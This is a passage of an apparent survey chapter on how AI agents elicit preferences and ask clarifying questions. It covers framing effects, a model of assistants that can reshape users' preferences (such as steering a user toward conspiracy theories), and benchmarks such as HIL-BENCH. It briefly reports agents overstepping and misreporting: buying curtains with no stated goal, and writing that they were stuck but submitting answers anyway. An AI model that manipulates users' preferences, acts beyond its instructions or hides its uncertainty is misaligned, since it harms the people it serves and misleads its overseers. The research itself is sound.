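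An agent that ignores how questions shape answers can become very confident of the wrong thing. In a later experiment, one student chose a safer bet over a long shot three times out of three, but priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, the student was satisfied with all of these answers. Suppose one agent hears only the choices and another hears only the prices. Both start at 50% and treat each answer as independent and 90% reliable. By Bayes' rule, the first agent ends up 99.9% sure that the student prefers the safer bet, and the second ends up equally sure that the student prefers the long shot. Each calculates that it has gained almost a full bit of information.

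This doesn't prove that the student had no preference. Slovic reports later work that traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people pricing the long shot too high relative to their choices. That would fit a real preference combined with a faulty way of setting prices. But as Slovic points out, "too high" here means only that the price disagrees with the choice. That disagreement doesn't show that the choice reflects the person's true preference.

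### Framing

A reversal involves two different kinds of question, but wording alone can also change an answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

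If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently if they had read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They attribute it to a general tendency to avoid risks when the wording makes an outcome look like a gain and to take risks when the wording makes it look like a loss.

Agents have to choose how to word their questions, and the wording can change the answer. On the company server, an agent could ask whether to "free up 40 gigabytes by clearing old logs" or whether to "permanently erase three years of sign-in records". Both might accurately describe the same command. The agent could also propose a cut-off of 30 days or of a year, and a principal who has never thought about the matter may adjust from whichever number comes first, as the students did when they set prices. *Constructive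 Alignment* (2026) adds that the order of questions can also change an answer. It also argues that people form preferences by using tools, because they learn what they can achieve and start to want it.

### When the agent can change the goal

These experiments involve single answers. An agent that works with someone for months might change what they want more permanently, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a model of this. In an assistance game, the person's goal $\theta$ stays fixed, and a question changes only the agent's belief about it. In their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, $\theta$ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it can change at every step. The rule for what happens next is

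$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $a$ the agent's action. The next state of mind, $\theta_{t+1}$, depends on what the agent does now. Each $\theta$ comes with its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another.

Suppose an assistant picks books for someone who likes long novels. If it leaves their tastes alone, they rate the novels it picks 6. If it instead steers them towards short thrillers until they prefer those, they rate the thrillers 10. With their original tastes, they would have rated the thrillers 2, and with their new tastes, they would rate the novels 4.

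| What the assistant does | Rating by the original person | Rating by the changed person |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves their tastes alone | 6 | 4 |
| Changes their tastes | 2 | 10 |

If the assistant tries to satisfy the person as they will be at the end, it compares 10 with 6 and changes their tastes. If it tries to satisfy the person as they were at the start, it compares 2 with 6 and leaves them alone. It could also take a weighted average of the original and changed person's ratings, in which case it should change the person's tastes if the changed person gets more than 40% of the weight. The assistant knows every number in the table but still can't tell what to do, because no question to the person will reveal the right weight.

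Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They also point out that the mathematics may not show whether the influence is good or bad. The same table could describe someone who dislikes exercise and learns to love it, and many people would then want the assistant to go ahead.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

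Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an agent could have when people's preferences change. Each one either leads the agent to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be much use.

| Objective | Whom or what the agent tries to satisfy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as they are then | Influence: a brief loss can be worth it if the changed person gives high ratings for long enough |
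| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Influence: the person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Influence: the agent may stop them from changing, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Influence remains possible, and the agent can't help them improve on that path |
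| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the agent | Caution: often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next moment only | Influence that works at once remains, and the agent can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
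| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, compared with doing nothing | Caution: if the versions disagree strongly, only doing nothing is allowed |

The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but seeing it changes him, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three. If it evaluates the outcome only by his final view, converting him is worthwhile even if it shows him just one.

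Going by Bob's initial preferences is safer if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and will convert him back if he stops being one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

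Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system gets its reward for clickbait immediately, and it has to look further ahead to account for users' later loss of trust.

The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable." A plan passes this test if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the agent picks one that can't be replaced with a better plan for one version of the person without making things worse for another. In the reading example, changing the person's tastes fails because the original person's rating falls from 6 to 2. Finding better novels, which the original person rates 7 and the changed person 5, would pass. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only plan that passes.

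The examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers chose, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Comparing a plan with "doing nothing" also requires knowing how the person would have developed without the agent, which is hard. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But the researchers warn that training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the final-reward objective, which can reward manipulation.

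### People who are still finding out what they like

An agent can change what someone says they want without changing what they like. Someone who has never eaten papaya may refuse it at first, then ask for more after trying it. Chan and colleagues model this kind of case with the assistive multi-armed bandit, a game in which the person is still learning what they like. In their experiments, there are four options, each with its own fixed probability of paying out, like a slot machine. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and the person sees whether it paid out. The robot sees the suggestions but not the results.

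If the robot assumes that the person already knows what they like, it can take the option they have suggested most often. But someone who has bad luck with the best option early on may stop suggesting it, so the robot never takes it and neither learns that it was the best. Chan and colleagues proved that a pair can get stuck like this permanently. They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner. Four of the five did worse with a robot that wrongly assumed they already knew what they liked than they did alone.

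Robots that expected people to learn could help those who were learning badly. In one version of the game, the robot either acted or let the person act. It learned by itself to try all the options so that the person could see the results, then let the person choose for a while, and finally stick with what seemed to be their favourite.

The best learners weren't always the easiest to help. One simulated learner repeated an option after a success and switched after a failure. This is a poor strategy without help, but it lets the robot infer exactly how each round went. With help, this learner fell only 3.5 payouts short of always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone. A language agent could get the same information by asking "Did you like it?" after each attempt. It could also suggest something the person would never have tried. Either way, the agent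 influences what people think they want by helping them discover something true about themselves.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies a similar idea to shopping. It divides a product's features by what a buyer needs to form a preference about them. Most people can say at once how much they want to spend. For some features they need to see examples, and for others, such as the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, they need an explanation first. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

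The researchers then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who had to learn about features in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all of a shopper's preferences from the start. When it had to learn them through up to five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the models explained technical features without being asked, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said.

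This is a good argument for agents that teach as well as ask, but it doesn't settle whether an agent's examples shape the preferences people form. Each simulated shopper has a target item that fixes the right answer for every feature before the conversation starts, so an agent can fail to develop a preference but can't create a false one. In the human study, any stated preference counted as a success, so the study doesn't show whether different examples would have led the same people to different sweaters.

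### Whether there is a utility function to find

Spizzirri (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *The Specification Trap*, first released in December 2025. An agent in an assistance game is unsure which utility function the person has, but it assumes they have one. Spizzirri argues that this assumption is a claim about values that no amount of behavioural data can justify.

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two outcomes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale. If Berlin was right, no utility function describes a person's values completely. The preference reversals also suggest this, because no single function can rank the safer bet both above and below the long shot. If so, an agent that spreads its belief over many utility functions is like one whose list of goals leaves out the true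 one, except that adding more functions won't help.

Designers could let an agent keep several goals without ranking them. Spizzirri replies that the agent still has to act, so it must weight the goals, choose arbitrarily or ask a person to decide, and that asking people every time would be too much work. This is a serious difficulty for a system that makes millions of decisions about what people may post online. But an agent that manages one company's server rarely faces conflicts between deep values, and asking its principal about each one is practical. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

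A utility function can be useful without being literally true. The fixed weights that Handa and colleagues gave each reader are surely too simple, but they predicted choices better than GPT-4 did.

### Which intents are at risk

Much of what an agent needs to know consists of facts about the principal's situation, such as whether the auditors need the logs until March or which Anna the principal means. People can misremember such facts, but the wording of a question doesn't create them. Most of the blockers in coding tasks are probably of this kind, and the psychological research is no reason for an agent to ask less about them.

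People may also have a preference they can't put into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an AI system predicted people better from their choices than from prompts they had written about what they wanted. Two choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from a prompt. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap largely to the difficulty of turning preferences into prompts, which suggests that the participants had preferences to express. But the participants often picked the less accurate method, so an agent can't rely on people to know how it should ask them.

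An agent can ask in two ways and compare the answers when a preference might depend on the question. Sometimes the comparison exposes a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave students two decisions at once, one about gains and one about losses, and 73% picked a combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the plainly better combination, a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When other students saw the totals, all of them chose the better one. In the disease problem, comparing the two versions doesn't show which answer is better. People who see both generally want to give the same answer to each, but they may not know which answer to give up.

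If a person answers two wordings of a question the same way, that is some evidence of a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest also checking whether the preference lasts, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. In one set of ratings used in AI research, 70.8% of people's ratings of equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Most judgements therefore changed little with the wording, though there were only three pairs of equivalent requests. Someone who misunderstands both wordings in the same way will also give matching answers. Each check also means asking the principal another question, so an agent should save checks for decisions that matter.

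People can also look back at a change in their preferences and accept or reject it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter described a series of trades that would drain their points. At the prices quoted earlier, for example, a student would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time. The other two refused to change and insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt. Most people seem to want to be consistent. But the experimenter pressed harder whenever a student resisted, so the questioning may have shaped some of the new answers as much as it had shaped the old ones.

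Approval after the event is especially weak evidence when the agent caused the change, because Bob, once converted, approves of his conversion. Approval beforehand is stronger evidence. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Their model can't directly represent wishes about one's own future wishes, and they suggest adding a way to do so. Even then, the assistant would have to decide what to do when Alice later asks it to ignore the earlier instruction and order fast food.

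Intents are most at risk when they involve unfamiliar trade-offs, especially between risks, or tastes that an agent can shape over a long time. The same task can also depend on plain facts. An agent deciding whether to delete a company's audit logs can look up or ask whether a regulator requires the company to keep them. If no rule applies, the principal has to weigh the price of another disk against a small chance of needing a record in three years, and may never have thought about it. The agent's question will then help form the answer, so it should mention both the space that deletion would free and the records it would destroy.

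## Do agents notice what they do not know?

As the logs example showed, an agent that is almost certain what a person wants sees little value in asking, even when it is wrong. If the agent on the company server is 99.9% sure that the principal wants every old log deleted, it will ask only if asking would lower its score by less than 0.07 points. But if one principal in five wants the audit logs kept, the agent will lose 60 points on one server in five by deleting them.

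Several groups measured in 2026 how often agents fail to notice that they are missing information. In the spring, leading coding agents overlooked most of the gaps in a test built to measure this. By December, the best agent completed nearly 80% of that test's tasks, which is almost impossible without finding the gaps. Newer agents clearly notice more, at least when told they can ask. It is much less clear whether they also avoid asking when they already know enough.

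### How HIL-BENCH works

The three kinds of blocker described at the start come from HIL-BENCH, a test that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They took 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of problems from real code projects, and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which an agent answers a plain-English question by writing a database query. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five details in each task, which produced 1,131 blockers. About 42% are missing details, 36% ambiguous details and 22% contradictory ones. One database task is about "overcrowded" schools but doesn't define how crowded a school has to be. In another, the agent has to find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

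A blocker had to be realistic, belong naturally to the task and matter enough that a wrong value would spoil the result. It also had to have one exact answer that the agent could not guess, find in the files or work out from the answer to another question. This ruled out details such as how many times a program should retry a failed connection, because an experienced programmer would guess three and probably be right.

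The researchers checked the HIL-BENCH tasks by running models on them. Models had to pass no more than 5% of the time when they had nobody to ask, and at least one had to pass about 90% of the time when every missing detail was restored. So when an agent fails a task, it is usually because it did not find something out.

The agent asks questions through a tool. A language model compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that blocker's exact resolution. Otherwise, it returns only "irrelevant question".

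Most of the blockers become apparent only during the work. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool, but no way to look at the database or the documents that came with it. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were the least affected, because both halves are often in the request itself. This is a problem for any agent that asks all its questions before it has looked at anything. But the 11% also depends on what the agent expected to find. A careful reader can see at once that "overcrowded" is vague and still reasonably assume that the database defines it.

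### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

An agent can fail this test by asking too little or too much, so Trinh and colleagues measure both. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are aimed at a blocker. *Recall* is the share of the blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

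If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each resolve a different blocker, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

When every relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies. With $h$ relevant questions out of $n$, and $k$ blockers in the task,

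$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2h}{n+k}$$

Asking another question raises an agent's expected Ask-F1 score if the question's chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 40% should therefore ask any question with a better than 20% chance of resolving one. This threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would misplace a comma or delete three years of records. Ask-F1 is a reasonable summary of how well an agent finds gaps, but it applies a fixed penalty to questions and, unlike the value of information, ignores the stakes.

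### The first results

The table gives the results from the original paper. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
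| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

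The models could do most of the work when they had the details, but very little when they had to notice what was missing. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although tasks averaged nearly four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but almost two thirds were irrelevant.

Every model passed far fewer of the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with the usual solution and carry on. A missing business definition is easier to recognise as a gap.

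The researchers also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by what went wrong. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on false beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge. In another, the model built its query on a column called "economic_resilience", although the documents explicitly stated that the database had no such column.

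Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. The paper emphasizes this behavior, reporting it in nine of the 20 database failures (45%) in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Claude had nobody to ask in those runs. When it could ask, the figure was eight out of 20. So an agent can notice a gap and still not ask about it, but these numbers are too small to show how often Claude does this.

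### The December 2026 ranking

The leading agent in the public ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* now scores 79.67. The page defines both Ask-F1 and the pass rate, and this score is almost certainly the pass rate. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for the leader. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 4.33, which is close to its average pass rate of 3.7% in the original paper and far from its Ask-F1 scores of 22% and 33%.

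The page still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a pass rate of 24%, but the ranking gives it 38.33. The older figure is the average of its two pass rates in the table above. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has risen by a similar amount, from about 20% to 35.33, while the scores of the two GPT models have changed by less than a point. Scale Labs gives no reason. Either the tasks or the way it ran Claude and Gemini must have changed, so comparing the old 24% with the new 80% would exaggerate the progress.

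Comparing agents only within the December ranking avoids this problem.

| Agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |

The best score is about twice that of the best model in the original paper. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7 at 41.7%. The margins of error are five or six points, so chance could explain both drops. Muse Wonder 1.0 led by almost 13 points when Scale Labs listed its top three in late October, but by December three newly added agents were within six points of it.

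The leading agent's pass rate of 79.7% gives a rough range for the share of blockers it finds. If its three attempts at a task always turn out alike, it passes 79.7% of single attempts. If they are independent, it passes only about 41%. Assuming that it finds each blocker with the same probability, independently of the others, and never fails for any other reason, it finds between 79% and 94% of them. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives between 60% and 78%. These estimates are loose, but they leave little doubt that the newer agents overlook fewer blockers.

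Three things limit what can be concluded from the ranking. The agents' instructions tell them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve. Most people don't tell their agents this, and *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) found that agents in commercial coding tools still missed many blockers. Developers can also practise on the 200 tasks that Scale has published, so familiarity with this kind of test may explain part of the rise. Finally, the pass rate doesn't penalise needless questions, so an agent could in principle lead the ranking while asking 50 questions per task.

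### Removing details from long tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the details automatically. A language model picks out information that an agent needs for a task, such as a file name or a cut-off, and deletes one or two pieces of it. In one office task, the agent has to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The altered version still names both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet, but leaves out the instruction to calculate the earnings.

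The researchers ran agents several times on each altered task to find out whether they could do without the missing detail. They call a task *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if only some succeeded, and *benign* if every attempt succeeded. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks. The benign tasks show what an agent does about a gap it could fill by itself.

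The wording of the request also affected the results. In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent passed 29.6% of the office tasks when the researchers deleted details, and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". A vague phrase can make a missing detail harder to notice than if it were simply deleted.

The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. The share of attempts in which they asked at least one depended heavily on the kind of work.

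| Model | Tasks with many software tools | Office tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in most attempts at the first two kinds of work but hardly ever when programming. This fits the HIL-BENCH finding that gaps in programming tasks are easy to overlook. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's pass rate on the programming tasks from 69% to 91%, but Sonnet's stayed at 79%.

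Pu and colleagues also had a language model judge the questions. Among attempts with at least one question, GPT-5.2 was rated as asking too much in 38% and too little in 21%, compared with 8% and 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. The figures for asking too little are surely underestimates, because they leave out every attempt in which the agent asked nothing. This excludes all of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts at the programming tasks, where it never asked a question.

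The benign tasks, which made up 20 of the 100 tasks with many tools, give a better measure of needless asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at all 100 tasks, so it must have asked in at least about 85% of its attempts at the benign ones. By this measure, it noticed gaps partly by asking almost every time.

### Ambiguous searches

In DiscoBench, the gap appears partway through a search. For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches in a row to answer. They then made each question ambiguous or factually wrong at one to three points. For example, a question that named a film might now give only its director and decade, which fit two films. If the agent picks the wrong one, every later search can go smoothly and still lead to the wrong answer. At each point, the agent can search, answer or ask a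 simulated user, who gives a clue if the question is well aimed.

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the best of eleven models, answered 43.1% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when the questions were unambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 81.0% of the unambiguous ones. The models were best at noticing factual errors, because a search turns up something that contradicts the question. They were worse at noticing that, for example, two films fit a description, because each film looks like a good answer.

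Agents miss some ambiguity because they aren't looking for it. When the researchers told them to watch for it, their average score for detecting it, an F1 like the one in HIL-BENCH, rose from 45.3% to 64.9% across ten models. The share of questions they answered correctly rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%. Most of the questions had two or three ambiguous points, and misreading one is enough to make the answer wrong.

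Noticing a gap is also a different skill from asking a good question about it. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task without the hint, but 94.7% of the questions it did ask were good.

In the paper, agents that searched and then asked got past an ambiguous point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after little searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues conclude that agents in the last group often knew there were several candidates but failed to ask about them.

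That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The agents decided how long to search, and they probably searched longest when the answer was hardest to find. A search may also run long only because nothing useful has turned up yet. The advantage of asking is easier to accept, though the test partly guarantees it because the simulated user always has a clue that settles the question.

### Acting without a task

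The most extreme of these experiments is in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026). Liu, Lin and colleagues stopped agents partway through tasks in three simulated settings (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop) and replaced the whole task description with "xxxx". They left everything else in place, including the record of earlier actions and the list of possible next ones. The instructions said the agent could either act or ask the user a question. The researchers collected ten responses from each of five models in each of 400 situations. The table shows how often the models acted without asking.

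| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models acted most readily when the next step was obvious. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe, while one that has picked up a phone and not yet gone anywhere has to decide where to take it. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious and 28.9% of the time when it was not.

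Continuing without a stated goal is sometimes reasonable. Whoever took the phone to the safe knew the task at the time, so the earlier steps are evidence about the goal, and opening a safe does no harm. Buying something is harder to defend. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey on a page of curtains. It wrote that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that grey must have been a requirement because it had clicked on it, and bought the curtains.

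DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows even more plainly that noticing isn't enough. In 920 of its 960 actions in the shop, it explicitly said that the user's requirements were missing or unclear. According to the language model that classified the responses, all 920 actions depended on the missing details. Yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passes 61.3% of the tasks in the December HIL-BENCH ranking. An agent can be fairly good at asking about a missing threshold in a database and still buy curtains without knowing what the user wants.

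Users don't type "xxxx", but an agent can lose instructions during a long job. Summer Yue's agent did when it condensed its record of the conversation. An agent that has lost instructions still has a full history and an obvious next step, much like the agents in this experiment.

Liu and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is partly to blame. Developers often train agents to imitate recorded examples of successful work, and in many examples the next step is predictable from the situation alone. A model can therefore learn to imitate them without paying much attention to the task. When the researchers trained seven models this way, the models gave less weight to the words of the task and more to their current surroundings as training went on. (These weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, since later words can carry information about the task too.)

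In a second experiment, which tested the models' choices directly, the researchers swapped the task for one that made the recorded next step wrong. In most settings, the models became more likely to take that step anyway as training continued. One model correctly restated its new task, to put two phones in a safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Their remedy is an extra penalty during training. For each example, they measure how hard the recorded response is to predict under its real task and under a similar but different one. The penalty applies if the gap between the two, measured as a ratio, becomes smaller than it was before training. This raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%, and made it less likely to repeat a step that no longer suited the task. An agent could improve in both ways without asking any more questions.

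### Good guesses and needless questions

HIL-BENCH shows that agents overlook gaps that matter, but not how often real requests contain such gaps. Its blockers are designed to be impossible to guess, so guessing always fails. People who want agents to act on a good guess can fairly object that this rules out their approach in advance. In ordinary work, many gaps have an obvious answer, as in LHAW's benign tasks.

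The list of blockers also makes agents look worse at asking than they are. An agent about to change a database might ask whether anyone else is using it. A colleague would think that sensible and answer, but if the list doesn't cover it, the tool returns "irrelevant question" and the agent's precision falls. The tool also rejects questions it classifies as too broad, and a question that covers two blockers resolves only one of them. Even by the test's own standard, the tool wrongly rejects about 9% of relevant questions. A real person might therefore welcome more than half of the questions from an agent with a precision of 50%.

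The most serious weakness is that every HIL-BENCH task has at least three blockers. An agent that always asked about the four details it found most doubtful might do well without being able to tell when to ask. Trinh and colleagues ran the complete versions of the tasks to check that the models could solve them, not to count needless questions. DiscoBench is better because it counts a question at an unambiguous point as an error. But its detection score combines needless questions with missed ones, so a low score could come from either. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.80 on ordinary tasks and 0.46 on tasks with an ambiguity to resolve. These scores show how much harder the ambiguous tasks are, but not how often the agent asked needlessly.

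A conclusive test would need several versions of each task: a complete one, one with a gap that the files fill, one with a gap that a sensible default fills, and one with a gap that only the person who assigned the task can fill. Agents would get the versions in random order and be able to ask questions, but would get no hint that anything might be missing. People who didn't know which version an agent had received would judge whether each question was reasonable, instead of checking it against a fixed list. The tasks would have to be new, and most should be complete, because an agent that meets a gap that stops it in every task learns nothing about when not to ask.

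Suppose two agents take such a test with 100 tasks, of which 20 have a gap that only the principal can fill and 80 are complete. Agent A asks a question in 90% of the tasks with a gap and 60% of the complete ones. Agent B asks in 70% and 5%, respectively. A looks better if we count only the tasks with gaps, which are the only kind in HIL-BENCH. Over all 100 tasks, A overlooks two gaps and asks needlessly 48 times, while B overlooks six and asks needlessly four times. A is the better choice only if an overlooked gap does more harm than 11 needless questions, which is likely when the agent is deleting audit logs but unlikely when it is picking the colour of a chart.

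## Can agents be taught to ask well?

Agents ask too little partly because their training rarely rewards questions. Developers commonly have people compare several replies to the same message, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. As Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, these raters see only the next reply. They tend to see a clarifying question as unfinished and prefer a full answer, even one based on a guess.

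Suppose ten people ask a model who won last year's football championship. Six mean American football and four mean soccer. An answer about American football satisfies six of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody yet, so raters who judge the reply immediately will prefer the guess. Suppose the raters instead wait until the user has replied and the model has answered. If that answer is right nine times out of ten, asking satisfies nine people.

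Zhang and colleagues rated each candidate question only after a simulated user had replied to it, by comparing the final answers. Ties went to answering directly, which discourages needless questions. They trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions that people had typed into Google, about 60% of which had several valid answers. The models' answers scored 4–5% higher than those of models trained with ordinary ratings. Models that could choose whether to ask also made that choice about 3% more accurately.

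Agents that write code or use tools have a similar problem. Developers often reward them for completing fully specified tasks, where asking a question can only waste time. Scale Labs notes that even when a task description leaves something out, an agent that guesses correctly by luck scores as well as one that asks.

### Stronger instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to ask. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh and colleagues tested several coding agents on HIL-BENCH tasks, first with default settings. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. The researchers then added instructions about when and how to ask, and an extra tool for asking. With the best setup for each, Codex passed 53% and Claude Code 15%.

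No single wording of the instructions suited both agents. When the instructions said that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail the task, Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. With the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and had a pass rate of 12%. Claude Code was affected more by whether it was allowed to settle a doubt by itself. The original instructions let agents skip a question if they could find the answer in the code. When revised instructions ruled out even answers implied by the code, Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22% in relative terms, which is less than three percentage points. The change did not help Codex.

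Wording may not explain the whole improvement. Some of these products discourage questions while the agent is writing code, and the agents used the researchers' extra tool much more readily than the built-in one.

Every HIL-BENCH task contains blockers, so the results don't show how many needless questions the same instructions would produce on complete requests. An agent forbidden to infer anything from files would have to ask about the audit logs even after reading a policy that answers the question.

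*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more specific instruction, which has the agent judge separately how sure it is of its next action and how unclear the request is. On the company server, an agent can be certain that a delete command will work but unsure whether the principal wants it. The method did better than existing approaches on several tests and with several models, without any retraining.

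### A separate detector

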